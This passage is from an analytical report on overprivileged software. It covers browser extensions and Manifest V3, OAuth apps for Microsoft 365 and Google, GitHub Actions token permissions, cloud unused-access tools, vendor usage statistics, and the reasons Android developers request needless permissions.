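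An earlier crawl gives a better idea of what an attacker could take. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* collected 101,414 Chrome manifests in August and September 2022 and found 4,169 extensions, about 4%, that could read the body of any web request. The body carries what a user submits, such as a password typed into a login form. Nineteen of these extensions had at least 500,000 users each. Extensions can also steal passwords by inserting a script into the login page, but 1,410 of the 4,169 could not do that, so an audit that looked only for script access would have missed them.

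These shares may not describe the store today. *Browser Extension (In)Security* (Fass, 2026) reports about 250,000 Chrome extensions with almost two billion active users. The 2024 crawl found roughly half as many extensions. In March 2024, 49.5% of Chrome extensions still used the older Manifest V2 format.

### What Manifest V3 changed

Google announced Manifest V3 in 2019 and enforced it gradually over the following years. Its most disputed change concerns extensions that block network requests, especially ad blockers. Under V2, blocking worked as follows:

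1. The browser passed the details of each request to the extension before sending it.
2. The extension's own code decided whether to allow it.
3. The browser sent or cancelled the request accordingly.

Under V3, most extensions must instead give the browser a set of rules in advance, such as one to block every request to a particular advertising server. The browser applies the rules to each request itself, through an interface called declarativeNetRequest. An extension that only blocks requests this way doesn't need to see the user's traffic, so the change reduces the access that blocking requires. Barth and colleagues had found the same kind of problem in Firefox, where extensions used interfaces that were more powerful than they needed.

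*Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google cited security and performance as its reasons for Manifest V3, and that critics have disputed both. V3 limits the number and complexity of the rules, so blockers that need more rules or more complex ones lose some of their function. Users who want the older kind of blocker now have to switch browsers.

The security argument seems sound for an extension that works within the rules, but the benefit disappears if the developer also requests the broader access. In the March 2024 manifests, 14.5% of extensions with the new interface also had "webRequest" permissions. V3 stopped most extensions from blocking requests through "webRequest", but they can still use it to observe requests. An extension with this permission and access to all sites can therefore copy a password from an outgoing request.

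V3 also moved host patterns from the "permissions" list to their own key, which makes them easier to find. Developers can still put `<all_urls>` there, and an extension with that pattern and the "scripting" permission can run its code in almost any page the user opens. V3 requires that the code come with the extension instead of from a remote server, but this does not reduce what the code can read.

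*Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024) tested how much the new format would hinder malicious extensions. The study converted 517 malicious V2 extensions by following Google's documentation, then ran them. With one additional manifest entry, which lists the extension's files that web pages may load, 290 of them (56%) could function under V3. Some of those might still be rejected in Google's store reviews. An attacker could also rewrite the code by hand instead of using the study's standard conversion, so V3 would not necessarily stop the other 44%.

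## How much access do connected apps and build pipelines hold without using it?

The studies of Android apps and extensions relied on the programs' code. A connected app usually runs on its developer's own servers, so outside investigators see little of its code and few of its calls to Google or Microsoft. They can compare the access the app requests with what its advertised functions seem to need, but they rarely know what access it uses. Build pipelines, which test and publish software automatically, are easier to inspect because many of their configuration files are public. But most of the files in the largest study did not mention permissions.

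### From consent to a standing grant

Suppose a company adds a holiday-booking app to Microsoft 365, Microsoft's suite of office software and online services. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Permissions*, describe how such an app gets its access:

1. The developer registers the app, which requests named permissions such as `Calendars.ReadWrite`.
2. Somebody at the company installs the app and accepts the permissions. Employees could once do this themselves, but since mid-2025 Microsoft's default has required an administrator's approval.
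3. Microsoft creates an identity for the app inside the company's account and attaches the granted permissions to it.
4. The app receives an access token that lists those permissions, and Microsoft checks each call against them.

Nothing in this sequence depends on what the app has done before. If the app reads calendars every day and never changes one, its next token will still let it change them.

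Apps can also keep their access for a long time. Li, Tian and Jin (2026), in *OAuthHub*, report that most services withdraw an app's access only after it has not accessed the user's data for six months, and that a few never withdraw it. Under a six-month rule, an app that reads one calendar entry every few months could keep all its permissions indefinitely, including those it has never used.

Permissions with similar names can grant very different access. Microsoft's `User.Read` lets an app read the profile of the person who signed in, while `User.Read.All` lets it read every profile in the organisation. An app with a delegated permission from Microsoft acts for a signed-in user and can reach only what that user can reach, whereas an application permission works without a signed-in user and can cover every mailbox or calendar in the company. Google's permissions can extend from one product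 to another. For example, a Google Docs add-on can request permission to send e-mail from the user's Gmail account, according to *XSS Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Application Add-Ons* (2019).

### Microsoft 365 apps compared with their peers

In September 2025, Longo and colleagues found 8,232 apps in Microsoft's marketplace. The listings did not give the apps' full permissions, so the researchers assembled a sample from four sources.

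| Source | How they obtained the permissions | Apps |
|---|---|---|
| Test account | A script installed marketplace apps, accepted the consent prompts and read the granted permissions from the administrator's portal | 432 |
| Their university | Administrators exported a list of the apps in an account with more than 35,000 users | 285 |
| Teams store | Microsoft's documented catalogue interface | 348 |
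| SharePoint store | An undocumented interface | 221 |

After the researchers removed duplicates, doubtful matches and unusable descriptions, 1,069 apps remained. They treat this small number as a sign of poor transparency, which is only partly fair because their script also failed when the consent step broke or an app required a separate registration. They also left out apps that asked for no permissions, which reduced the number further and means the results describe only apps that request some access.

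These apps requested between 1 and 32 permissions each, out of more than 300. The most common was `User.Read`, which 48% of them requested. To look for excess, Longo and colleagues compared each app with others that did a similar job. They used software to sort the apps into 24 topics based on their descriptions, then used three statistical methods to find unusual sets of permissions within each topic. All three methods flagged the same 139 apps, or 13% of the sample.

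The researchers also scored each permission to show which ones made an app unusual. For a permission that the app requests, the score is

$$s = \frac{\log(1/p)}{\log n}$$

where n is the number of apps in the topic and p is the share of them that request the permission. In a topic of 64 apps, a permission that only one app requests scores 1, a permission that eight request scores 0.5, and one that they all request scores 0. A matching formula covers common permissions that an app leaves out.

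This score measures how rare a permission is, which is a weak guide to whether the app needs it. It did flag monday.com, a project-management app that requested permission to change how every user in the organisation logs in. But it also flagged Brochesia, an app for helping on-site workers, because all its permissions were confined to a single team, which was true of few other apps. Two notification apps that requested permission to read Teams conversations passed as normal because many other notification apps requested the same thing. Comparing an app with its peers can't reveal excessive requests when most developers in a topic make them.

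Longo and colleagues examined eight of the 139 apps by hand. In their summary, they count six as having permissions that seem excessive or hard to justify, but their descriptions of the individual cases support only four. Of the other four, one asked for too little to do its job, two had suitably narrow permissions, and one had broad permissions that they thought its function could justify. So 13% is not an estimate of how many Microsoft 365 apps are overprivileged, and the true share could be much higher or lower. The researchers recommend the method for choosing which apps to review first.

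They also had GPT-5.2, a language model, compare the descriptions of the most and least unusual apps with their permissions. It judged that most of the unusual apps had permissions that fitted their purpose but were risky, usually because they were too broad. For example, the mind-mapping app Mindomo needs to store files, but it requested a permission that covers all files across the organisation. These judgements rely on marketplace descriptions, and the study did not observe the apps running.

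### Google apps, judged one at a time

Two studies of Google apps come closer to measuring need, because the researchers assessed each app individually. Harkous, Rahman and colleagues (2016), in *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart*, reviewed 100 apps that worked with Google Drive, chosen at random in May 2015 from those featured in Google's Chrome store. They connected each app to a test account, recorded the permissions it requested and worked out the narrowest permissions it needed. For example, a PDF converter can let the user choose a file in a window that Google provides, so it needs only per-file access, which covers the files the user opens or creates with the app.

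By this test, 64 of the 100 apps asked for more than they needed. All 64 had requested access to every file in the user's Drive, and in 48 apps per-file access could have replaced the unneeded permissions. The count may be too low, because the reviewers accepted that an app needed full access if it needed the contents of files and had its own file browser instead of Google's. In some of these apps, the developer's design may have created the need.

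Li, Tian and Jin (2026) found excessive requests in a higher share of apps, 50 of 62 (81%), in Google's marketplace for business users. Two of them independently judged what each app needed from its description, then settled their disagreements. The two studies define excess differently, so their percentages do not show that requests became more excessive. Harkous and colleagues (2016) counted an app only if Google offered a narrower permission that would have been enough. Li, Tian and Jin also counted excess that the developer could not avoid. They give the example of a travel feature that extracts itineraries from flight confirmations, which has to request all of the user's e-mail because Gmail has no narrower permission that would work.

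The sampling also differs, because Li, Tian and Jin picked apps for variety and stopped when ten in a row had revealed no new kind of access. This works well for learning what kinds of access apps request, but it doesn't give a reliable percentage for the whole marketplace. Comprehensive figures are hard to get anyway because Google's third-party apps are not gathered in one place, a problem that *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021) also raises.

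### What 99.8% of GitHub workflows had in common

GitHub Actions is GitHub's automation service. Developers put a file called a workflow in their repository, listing which jobs to run and when, such as testing the code whenever somebody changes it. GitHub gives each job a token for the repository that stops working when the job ends. Originally, that token could read and write throughout the repository unless the job came from an outsider's proposed change.

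Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and classed 99.8% as overprivileged, meaning they had read-write instead of read-only access to the repository. They argued that a pipeline should not be able to change the code, because it can do most of its work by reading the code and writing to deployments. They did not check whether each workflow needed to change the code.

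Almost the entire figure comes from the default. Only 900 of the workflows (0.2%) contained a `permissions` field, which developers can use to set the token's access. The other 99.8% used the repository's default. Of those 900, 62% set read-only access, so at most about 340 workflows (0.08% of the total) can have had write access because their own file granted it.

Some workflows need write access, for example to commit corrected files or publish a release. These workflows were probably more common in this sample than on GitHub generally, because Koishybayev and colleagues found their repositories by searching for events that GitHub's automation account generated between 2019 and July 2021. This search left out repositories whose workflows neither updated the repository nor called GitHub's interfaces, and a workflow that only runs tests is especially unlikely to need write access.

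The workflow files also don't show every restriction. In April, GitHub (2021) introduced the `permissions` field and a setting that let administrators make read-only access the default for a repository or organisation. A workflow in a repository with that setting would look overprivileged in the study even if its token could only read. This probably affected few workflows, because the setting was about three months old when the search period ended. Nearly all these workflows relied on a default that normally included write access, but it isn't known how many could have worked without it.

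GitHub could have given pipelines less access by default. Koishybayev and colleagues compared GitHub with GitLab, another code-hosting service, whose built-in pipelines could write to the code only if a developer set up a key for that purpose.

### After the default changed

When GitHub let developers restrict the token's access in 2021, it kept read-write as the default. But once a workflow declares any permission in the `permissions` field, GitHub sets every undeclared permission to none. A developer who adds one line granting read access to the code therefore removes all the other access the token would have inherited.

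In February 2023, GitHub (2023) called its old default too permissive and switched to read-only tokens for new organisations and new personal repositories. Existing ones kept their settings. A new repository in an organisation inherits that organisation's setting, so a project started in an older organisation after the change could still begin with write access. Four months later, GitHub (2023) reported that a significant number of workflows still had full write access by default without needing it. It released a tool that monitors workflows and recommends the minimum permissions.

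Later research suggests that the problem persists, though it doesn't repeat the 2022 measurement. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2025) drew on 27,863 workflow files from active Java, Python and C++ projects. It found widespread departures from recommended practice, with permissions among the main gaps.

*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) examines the excess permissions that would remain even if developers gave every job exactly the permissions it needed. A job consists of steps, many of which run components written by outsiders, and all the steps share one token. The paper's example is a job that checks the formatting of documents in a pull request (a proposed change to the repository).

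| Step | Permission it needs | Permissions it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the code | Read contents | Read contents, write to pull requests |
| List the changed files | Read pull requests | Read contents, write to pull requests |
| Check the files and post comments | Write to pull requests | Read contents, write to pull requests |

On GitHub, permission to write includes permission to read. The second step can therefore approve a pull request, though it only has to read one. If Nᵢ is the set of permissions that step i needs, the smallest grant that lets the whole job run is

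$$G = \bigcup_i N_i$$

and step i holds an excess of G minus Nᵢ. The excess is zero for every step only if all the steps need the same permissions, which is unusual.

In the current version of their paper, the researchers applied this test to 12,915 jobs they collected from popular repositories in October 2026. They estimated each step's needs from a database of common components and classed 5,986 jobs (46.3%) as overprivileged. The share was 97% among jobs for which the database covered more than one step. The 46.3% figure does not show an improvement on 99.8%, because a job with a perfectly written `permissions` field could still fail the newer test.

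Moazen and colleagues also ran some of the jobs they had classified as overprivileged. Of the 39 that completed, 38 had at least one step that didn't use all the job's permissions. That number fell to 14 when they ignored permissions to read what anyone can already read on a public repository. Most of the excess in this small test was therefore harmless on public repositories, but it could matter on private ones.

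In 2026, compromised software packages running inside a workflow step collected the job's shared token and used its write permission to commit stolen secrets to the victims' repositories. A read-only token would have prevented those commits, although the attackers might still have sent the secrets elsewhere.

### Requested access and inherited access

An OAuth app's excess access usually appears in its request, because the developer lists the scopes and a user or administrator accepts them. Most workflows in the 2022 study requested no permissions, so their declared set (D) was empty, but their granted set (G) normally included write access to the repository. An auditor who compared only declared permissions with needed ones would have found no excess in 99.8% of the workflows.

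A provider can reduce inherited access by changing one default setting, as GitHub did for new organisations. Developers whose workflows need to write must then declare that permission, or the job will fail. Changing the default for existing repositories is riskier because it would stop any workflow that relies on inherited write access, and the workflow files don't show which ones do.

Changing a default would not help an app whose developer had no narrower scope to request. Koishybayev and colleagues describe two outside pipeline services, TravisCI and CircleCI, that requested read-only access to code on GitLab and on Bitbucket, another code host. On GitHub, the same services had to request full access to all of a user's public and private repositories because GitHub offered them no narrower scope. The provider has to create a narrower scope, and developers then have to adopt it. They may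 not, since most of the Google Drive apps still requested access to every file in 2015, when per-file access was already available.

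## How much cloud access goes unused, and how do providers measure it?

Unlike outside investigators of connected apps, a cloud provider can see which permissions are used, because it checks every request an identity makes and can record the outcome. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft use these records to tell customers which permissions have gone unused. Their tools compare granted permissions (G) with used ones (U), so the results depend on how far back the records go and which kinds of request they include.

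### AWS: three tools built on two records

AWS records each identity's last attempt to use each service that the identity's policies allow. AWS calls this last-accessed information and keeps it for at least 400 days. For many services it also records individual actions. It started doing so in April 2020 for its storage service S3, in April 2021 for three other services and in May 2023 for the rest.

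For individual actions, the record covers management operations, such as creating a storage bucket, but not data operations, such as reading a file in the bucket. It also omits `iam:PassRole`, the permission to assign a role to an AWS service. It is based only on the policies attached to the identity, so it leaves out access granted by a bucket's own policy. An entry for a service doesn't prove successful use, because AWS includes attempts that it refused.

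IAM Access Analyzer turns this record into a list of findings. It reports roles, passwords, access keys and permissions that went unused during a window the administrator sets, which can be 1 to 365 days and is 90 by default. According to AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer*, it evaluates only identities and permissions that have existed for the whole window, so a role created last week won't appear as unused under the default setting. InfoQ (2023) reported that the tool could detect unused access to any service but could examine individual actions for only about 200 services.

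Since June 2024, the analyzer has also recommended fixes. It provides a link for deleting an unused role, password or key and suggests a narrower policy when permissions go unused, but the customer has to make the change (AWS, 2024).

A third tool writes a new policy from a log of past activity, which researchers call policy mining. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes the process:

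1. An administrator picks an identity and a period of up to 90 days.
2. The tool reads that period's entries in CloudTrail, AWS's log of calls to its programming interfaces, and lists the services and actions that the identity used.
3. It writes a policy template from the list. For some services it can't identify the actions, and the administrator has to fill them in.
4. The administrator adds or removes permissions and replaces placeholders with the names of particular resources.
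5. The administrator attaches the new policy and removes the old one.

The identity keeps all its previous access until somebody removes the old policy. The template has the same gaps as the last-accessed record, so the administrator must add `iam:PassRole` and any data operations that the identity needs. The tool reads both successful and refused requests, so a template could include an action that the identity attempted but had no permission to perform. An administrator who accepted that template without reading it would grant new access.

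### Google Cloud: observed use plus a forecast

Google's IAM recommender examines roles, the bundles of permissions that an administrator grants to a person or program on Google Cloud. It compares the permissions in a role with those the holder used in the last 90 days, or since the grant if that was more recent, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*. By default, it makes no recommendation until it has 90 days of data. Customers can lower this minimum to 30 or 60 days for roles granted on a project, though Google warns that the recommendations may be less accurate.

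The recommender then uses a machine-learning model to add permissions that the holder hasn't used but will probably need. The model learns partly from which permissions other customers use together. If people who use permissions A and B often also use C, it may keep C for somebody who has used only A and B. It also uses data on which permissions Google has bundled in its ready-made roles and how similar the permissions' names are.

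In one of Google's examples, a service account (an identity for a program) had the Editor role, which includes 5,069 permissions. It used four of them in 90 days, all for handling stored files, and the model inferred that it was likely to need a fifth. The recommender suggested replacing Editor with a role that gives full control of stored files.

Some of the recorded use is incidental. Opening a virtual machine's settings page in Google's web console counts as using the permission to view the machine, even if the person came to change something else. A program that calls the function for testing its own permissions effectively uses every permission it tests, so one call could make many idle permissions look active.

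The recommender also skips some grants, including any role with a condition attached, and does not cover access that customers control through other systems, such as access control lists. It never applies a recommendation automatically. If the administrator replaces a role with one of Google's ready-made ones, the holder will usually keep some unused permissions, possibly many. A custom role can fit more closely, but the customer has to maintain it as Google's services change.

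### Microsoft: a retired product and a changed definition

Microsoft used to sell Entra Permissions Management, which tracked permissions on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's own Azure. In April 2025 it announced that it would retire the product on October 1. Goldstein (2025), in *The Future of CIEM in Microsoft Defender for Cloud*, told customers that the permission tools already in Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's cloud security product, would continue. (CIEM, or cloud infrastructure entitlement management, is the industry's name for such tools.) Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm, says the retirement left no direct replacement and reports that Microsoft worked with another vendor, Delinea, to move customers across. These accounts are compatible, because Microsoft still finds unused permissions through Defender for Cloud but doesn't offer a direct replacement for the separate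 product.

Microsoft's Defender for Cloud used to judge whether an identity was inactive by its sign-ins over 45 days, so a program that signed in every day counted as active even if it never used one of its roles. According to a notice reproduced in Devicebase's *Upcoming change to CIEM recommendation logic* (2025), Microsoft switched in December 2025 to looking for role assignments that went unused over 90 days. It doesn't count identities less than 90 days old as inactive. On AWS, it restricted its recommendations about inactive identities to those whose permissions it could evaluate reliably. Counts of inactive identities from before and after the change therefore aren't directly comparable.

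For Azure, Microsoft's *Enable Permissions Management (CIEM)* lists three recommendations: reduce over-provisioned identities to the permissions they need, remove unused identities, and remove "super identities", which have access to everything. Microsoft supplies guidance for carrying out these recommendations, so here too the customer decides whether to follow them.

| Tool | Window | Main gaps or distortions | Removes access by itself? |
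|---|---|---|---|
| AWS last-accessed information | At least 400 days for services | No data operations at action level; includes refused attempts | No |
| AWS unused access analyzer | 1 to 365 days, 90 by default | Relies on the last-accessed record | No |
| AWS policy generation | Up to 90 days | No data operations; includes refused attempts | No |
| Google IAM recommender | Up to 90 days | Skips conditional grants; counts incidental use | No |
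| Microsoft Defender for Cloud | 90 days | Limited coverage of AWS identities | No |

### What a 90-day window misses

All these tools can mistake a rarely used permission for an unneeded one. A simple model shows how often. Suppose an identity needs a permission at random times, on average r times a year, and an observer watches for W years. Divide the window into n short intervals. The chance of a use in any one interval is about rW/n, so the chance of seeing none in the whole window is

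$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\left(1-\frac{rW}{n}\right)^n = e^{-rW}$$

If a task runs once a year on average (r = 1), the chance of seeing no use in a 90-day window, or about 0.247 years, is e^−0.247, which is 78%.

| Average use | Missed in 45 days | Missed in 90 days | Missed in 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 23% | 5% | Under 0.01% |
| Quarterly | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| Yearly | 88% | 78% | 37% |
| Every five years | 98% | 95% | 82% |

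The model assumes that each use is independent of the last, which isn't true of tasks on a fixed schedule. If a company closes its accounts on the same date every year, a randomly placed 90-day window misses the event 75% of the time, but a full year always includes it. Longer windows help much less with emergencies, such as restoring a database after a failure. If a task occurs at random, once a year on average, the window would have to be three years long to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, which is well beyond the longest setting in AWS's analyzer.

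A tool that flags unused permissions can have a low error rate and still wrongly flag most of the permissions that are rarely needed. For example, a role might have 1,000 permissions, of which its holder needs 10 every day, 20 about once a year and 970 never. After 90 days, the tool would flag the 970 and, on average, about 16 of the 20. Only 1.6% of its warnings would be wrong, but removing every flagged permission would take away most of those needed for occasional work. If a single yearly job uses all 20, the tool will tend to flag all of them or none.

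The damage may also take a long time to appear. If people need a removed permission once a year on average, the chance that anyone needs it in the next 90 days is only 22%. Ninety days without a problem is therefore weak evidence that the removal was safe. Testing a mined policy by building it from one quarter's log and checking it against the next has the same weakness, because both logs will often contain no record of a job that runs about once a year.

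AWS has acknowledged the problem of short records. In April 2021, it published an example in which an administrator removed permissions that a role hadn't used, although AWS then had only 12 days of action-level data for its computing service EC2. It added that longer records would let customers make decisions about less frequent uses. Under the model, a 12-day record has a 67% chance of missing even a monthly task. Yet the instructions for policy generation recommend the shortest possible period because the tool then finishes sooner, which is poor advice for any identity with occasional duties.

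Google's forecasts may recover some of the missing permissions, particularly those usually used alongside permissions the identity has already used. They are likely to be less useful for unusual work, because Google Cloud protects customers' privacy by dropping uncommon patterns of use before it trains its general model, and these will include some of the rarest tasks. Ready-made roles can compensate only if Google's staff anticipated the combination of permissions the task needs.

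But longer windows are slower to reveal unused access. With a 365-day window, a permission that a contractor used on the last day of a project will look active for another year. Whatever the window, a mined policy would also keep any access that an identity uses without needing it, the way the plumber's bookkeeping app used contacts.

### What the published percentages count

Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that identities used 1% of the permissions granted to them. The data came from more than 500 risk assessments covering AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. Over 60% of the identities had used none of their permissions in 90 days, and more than half were "super admins" with access to all permissions and all resources.

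The 1% is hard to interpret because Microsoft doesn't explain how it averaged across identities. In an invented example with 100 accounts, 50 are administrators who each have 10,000 permissions and use 100 of them. The other 50 accounts each have 100 permissions and use 50. Pooling all the permissions gives a usage rate of 1.5%, but averaging the accounts' individual rates gives 25.5%. The pooled rate is so low because administrators hold most of the permissions, and it hides that the other half of the accounts have permissions that fit their work fairly well.

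A year later, Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) gave a figure of 2% for 2023, based on 209 million identities in its customers' clouds. The figure for workload identities, which belong to software rather than people, was 3%. The rise from 1% to 2% doesn't establish that customers improved, because both numbers are rounded and the samples may differ. The denominator is also unclear. The 2024 report describes 2% of "51,000 permissions granted", which seems to be the number of different permissions that exist, not the much larger number of grants held by 209 million identities.

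The same report describes one large improvement, a fall in the share of inactive workload identities from 80% in 2022 to 40% in 2023. Microsoft credited greater awareness among its customers and Entra Permissions Management, the product it was then selling. It offered no comparison with organisations that didn't use the product, and many new, active identities could also have lowered the share.

Other vendors' figures are similarly low. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* reports that Permiso, a cloud security company, found in 2022 that users and roles used 5.3% of their permissions, while cloud security tools used 11%. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* counted identities instead and found that more than 90% used less than 5% of the permissions they had been granted. That finding doesn't show how much the remaining identities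 used, so it can't be converted into an average.

Oso, which sells software for controlling permissions, and the data security company Cyera examined employees' access to business applications. Oso's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers with 3.6 billion permissions, an average of 1,500 each. The workers used 4% of those permissions over 90 days.

Much of the excess seems to come from people who don't use an application at all. In most of the applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. If both the 4% and the 17% are pooled across permissions, active users held about 24% of the total, and about four-fifths of the unused permissions belonged to people who were inactive in that application. A company could remove those permissions by closing idle accounts, without working out which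 permissions active employees need.

Oso also counts permissions by type of resource, not by individual resource. If an employee can read 1,000 documents and reads one, Oso treats the permission to read documents as fully used. Oso's *The World Is Overpermissioned. That's a Problem for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a sales manager who has eight types of permission and access to 500 sales opportunities. In 90 days she views 15 opportunities and edits 3, so she has used two of the eight types, or 25%. Those two types count as fully used, although she could have viewed and edited all 500 opportunities, and used only 18 of those 1,000 possible combinations, or 1.8%. To capture this difference, Oso separately measured access to sensitive data and found that workers accessed 9% of what they could reach.

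Oso says its study is, to its knowledge, the first to examine how permissions are used in production. Microsoft had published such figures for cloud platforms five years earlier, so Oso's claim could at most apply to business applications. Oso also acknowledges that its sample consists of companies that already invest in tools for managing access and data risk. Companies without such tools might have more unused access, but this can't be determined from the sample.

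All these publishers sell products that find or reduce unused access. That doesn't make the figures false, and providers have no obvious way to observe use except through customers' accounts. But the publishers chose the samples, definitions and headline numbers, and outsiders can't rerun the calculations. Parkinson and colleagues cite the 1% in their work on AI agents and properly attribute it to one vendor's analysis. The figures are strong evidence that unused permissions are common in the accounts these companies examined. They don't support a precise percentage for organisations in general, or a trend from 1% to 4%.

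### Why a count is a poor measure of risk

In Google's example, replacing the Editor role removes thousands of permissions, so the service account uses a much larger share of those it has left. But the account keeps the permission to delete stored files, one of the four it had used. If an attacker took over the account, the company's files would be as exposed as before, although its databases and virtual machines would be safer.

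Google gives its highest priority to recommendations about storage buckets and datasets that anyone on the internet can reach, and lower priority to those about broad roles such as Editor. Microsoft classified over half of all permissions as high-risk, meaning their misuse could leak data or disrupt a service. That label is too broad to give administrators much help in deciding what to remove first.

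Another option is to weight each permission by what it can change. AWS already classifies its actions as list, read, tagging, write or permissions management. For AI agents, Parkinson and colleagues suggest scores of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. They intend the scores for comparing possible actions and say they don't estimate likely losses. Ranking cloud accounts by their total scores would sometimes mislead. Ten unused permissions to read public files would score 10, while one unused permission to change access policies would score 9, even though its holder might be able to use it to obtain all the others.

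The danger of a permission can also depend on which permissions other identities have. Google's recommender identifies service accounts that can impersonate an account in another project, which may in turn be able to impersonate a third account. One permission at the start of such a chain can give access to several projects. If the service account is actively using that permission, Google Cloud won't recommend removing it, because the recommender can't safely determine whether the work depends on it.

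## Why do developers request more than they use?

Some of the excess access in a declaration comes from developers listing permissions their programs could do without, and the rest comes from permission systems that may offer nothing narrower.

Counting operations instead of permissions captures both kinds. Let O be the operations a program needs, D its declared permissions, and c(D) all the operations those permissions cover. Let P be the set of available permissions that covers O with the fewest extra operations. If the declaration covers everything the program needs, then

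$$|c(D)\setminus O| = \underbrace{|c(D)\setminus O| - |c(P)\setminus O|}_{\text{avoidable}} + \underbrace{|c(P)\setminus O|}_{\text{built in}}$$

Suppose a program needs one operation, and the only permission that covers it also covers nine others. The developer also declares a second permission, which covers four more operations that the program never performs. The program then has access to 13 operations it doesn't need. The developer could have avoided four of them by leaving out the second permission, but the other nine come with the permission the program needs. A count of unused permissions would include only the second permission and miss those nine operations.

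### Mistakes a developer could avoid

Stowaway flagged needless permission requests, and Felt and colleagues traced many of them to particular mistakes. Google's documentation was so incomplete that developers had to guess or rely on message boards.

| Cause | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Similar names | The app needs either the network-state or the Wi-Fi-state permission, and the developer requests both | 71% of apps that needlessly requested Wi-Fi state did need network state; the reverse was true of 32% |
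| Another app does the work | The developer requests the camera permission, but the phone's own camera app takes the picture | 81% of apps that needlessly requested the camera permission opened the camera app |
| Related methods | The app only reads settings, and the developer requests permission to change them | Two apps in the hand-checked sample of 40 |
| Copied advice | A web page wrongly states that a certain Wi-Fi notification requires a permission | One hand-checked app; the page was Google's third result for that notification in May 2011 |
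| Outdated permissions | The developer requests a location permission that Android deprecated in 2008 | 8% of overprivileged apps |
| Test leftovers | The developer forgets to remove permission to simulate a location | Every app with this needless permission also had a real location permission |

The camera result is persuasive because the mistake is understandable. The app takes pictures through the camera app, and only the camera app needs the permission. But the sample is small. Stowaway flagged 260 apps in the main group, and about 6% of those had a needless camera permission, so the 81% is roughly 13 of 16 apps.

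The Wi-Fi figures are weaker evidence that names cause confusion. Many apps need to check the network state for ordinary reasons, so the percentage could be high even among apps that requested Wi-Fi state for unrelated reasons. Isolating the effect of the names would require comparing the 71% with the share of all apps that need network state.

Felt and colleagues concluded that most developers were trying to request the right permissions, since most flagged apps requested only a few extra. They also noted that developers had a reason to over-request on purpose, because Android would not automatically install an update that asked for more permissions.

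### Do developers learn from each other?

In *Asking for (and about) Permissions Used by Android Apps*, Stevens, Ganz and colleagues (2013) tested whether developers make more mistakes with some permissions than with others. They ran Stowaway on 10,300 free apps from several Android markets and collected about 5,300 questions mentioning a permission from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. For each of 94 permissions, they compared the number of needless requests with how many apps requested it, how many API functions it controlled, and how many other permissions controlled parts of the same classes (groups of related functions).

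Only popularity had a significant effect. If A is the number of apps that request a permission and M the number that request it needlessly, their model gives approximately

$$M \propto A^{0.58}$$

A permission that is ten times as popular as another has about 3.8 times as many needless requests, but the share of its requests that are needless is about 62% lower. Stevens and colleagues suggest that developers handle popular permissions better because programmers have discussed them more thoroughly. They checked several Stack Overflow examples that used common permissions and found that nearly all listed the minimum required. In one exchange, the top answer told the questioner to drop a permission. Copying code can therefore reduce needless requests as well as cause them.

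But the pattern could arise even if Stack Overflow had no effect. Suppose 1% of apps request any given permission by mistake. If half of all apps need the permission, about 2% of its requests will be needless, but if only 1% of apps need it, half will be. The popular permission looks better understood even though developers make the same number of mistakes with both. The study also found that permissions with more needless requests tended to have more questions, probably because popularity increases both. That correlation can't show whether the answers prevented mistakes.

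Individual permissions give better clues. Of the 429 apps that requested `ACCESS_LOCATION_EXTRA_COMMANDS`, over 99% had no apparent use for it, compared with 3% for the two ordinary location permissions. Stevens and colleagues suspect that developers requested every location permission to make sure their code worked. The rate was equally high among 438 apps that requested permission to attach file systems, such as a memory card. Stevens and colleagues suspected false alarms in this case, because an app can run the relevant Linux command without going through the API. However, Felt and colleagues had found an app that requested the same permission only to learn when storage became available, even though this required no permission. Confusion over the permission's name probably explains some of the 438 cases, though the study doesn't show how many.

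### Unusual permissions and third-party libraries

A developer can also request a permission that the code uses but the app's main job doesn't require. Taylor, Beresford and Martinovic (2017), in *There are Many Apps for That*, looked for such cases by comparing apps with similar functions, such as flashlights or alarm clocks. They assembled 2,500 groups, each from the top 20 results of a common search in Google's app store. They called an app's use of a sensitive permission aggressive if at most 10% of its group, or two apps in 20, used that permission.

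The researchers then examined lists of recently used apps from 28,476 phones. On average, 43.5% of those apps had a similar alternative that used permissions less aggressively. About 81.5% of the suggested replacements had user ratings within half a star of the original.

The alternatives don't always require fewer permissions, although the paper's abstract says they do. The ranking penalises rare permissions, so a phonebook app that uses only the camera can rank below one that reads and writes contacts. The 43.5% figure suggests that many developers could have provided the main function without the unusual permission. It doesn't show that requesting the permission was a mistake, because it may support a feature that some users want.

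Replacing the apps would have reduced a phone's overall exposure much less than one might expect from the 43.5% figure, because a permission disappears from the phone's total only if every app that uses it has a suitable replacement. About 37% of the phones would have had no fewer permissions in total, 31% would have had one fewer, and 13% two fewer.

Taylor and colleagues also searched a sample of 1,400 apps with rare permissions for third-party libraries, which developers add for purposes such as advertising. In 358 apps (25.6%), a library contained calls protected by one of the rare permissions, most often location. Android gives a library the same permissions as the app that contains it, so these libraries could use the rare permissions too.

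This doesn't show that libraries caused the requests. A developer may have declared the location permission because a library's instructions called for it, in which case removing the library would make the permission unnecessary. Or the developer may have wanted location for a feature of the app, and the library used the permission because the app already had it. The researchers examined the code without running it, so they couldn't measure how often the libraries made these calls.

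### When the narrowest permission is too broad

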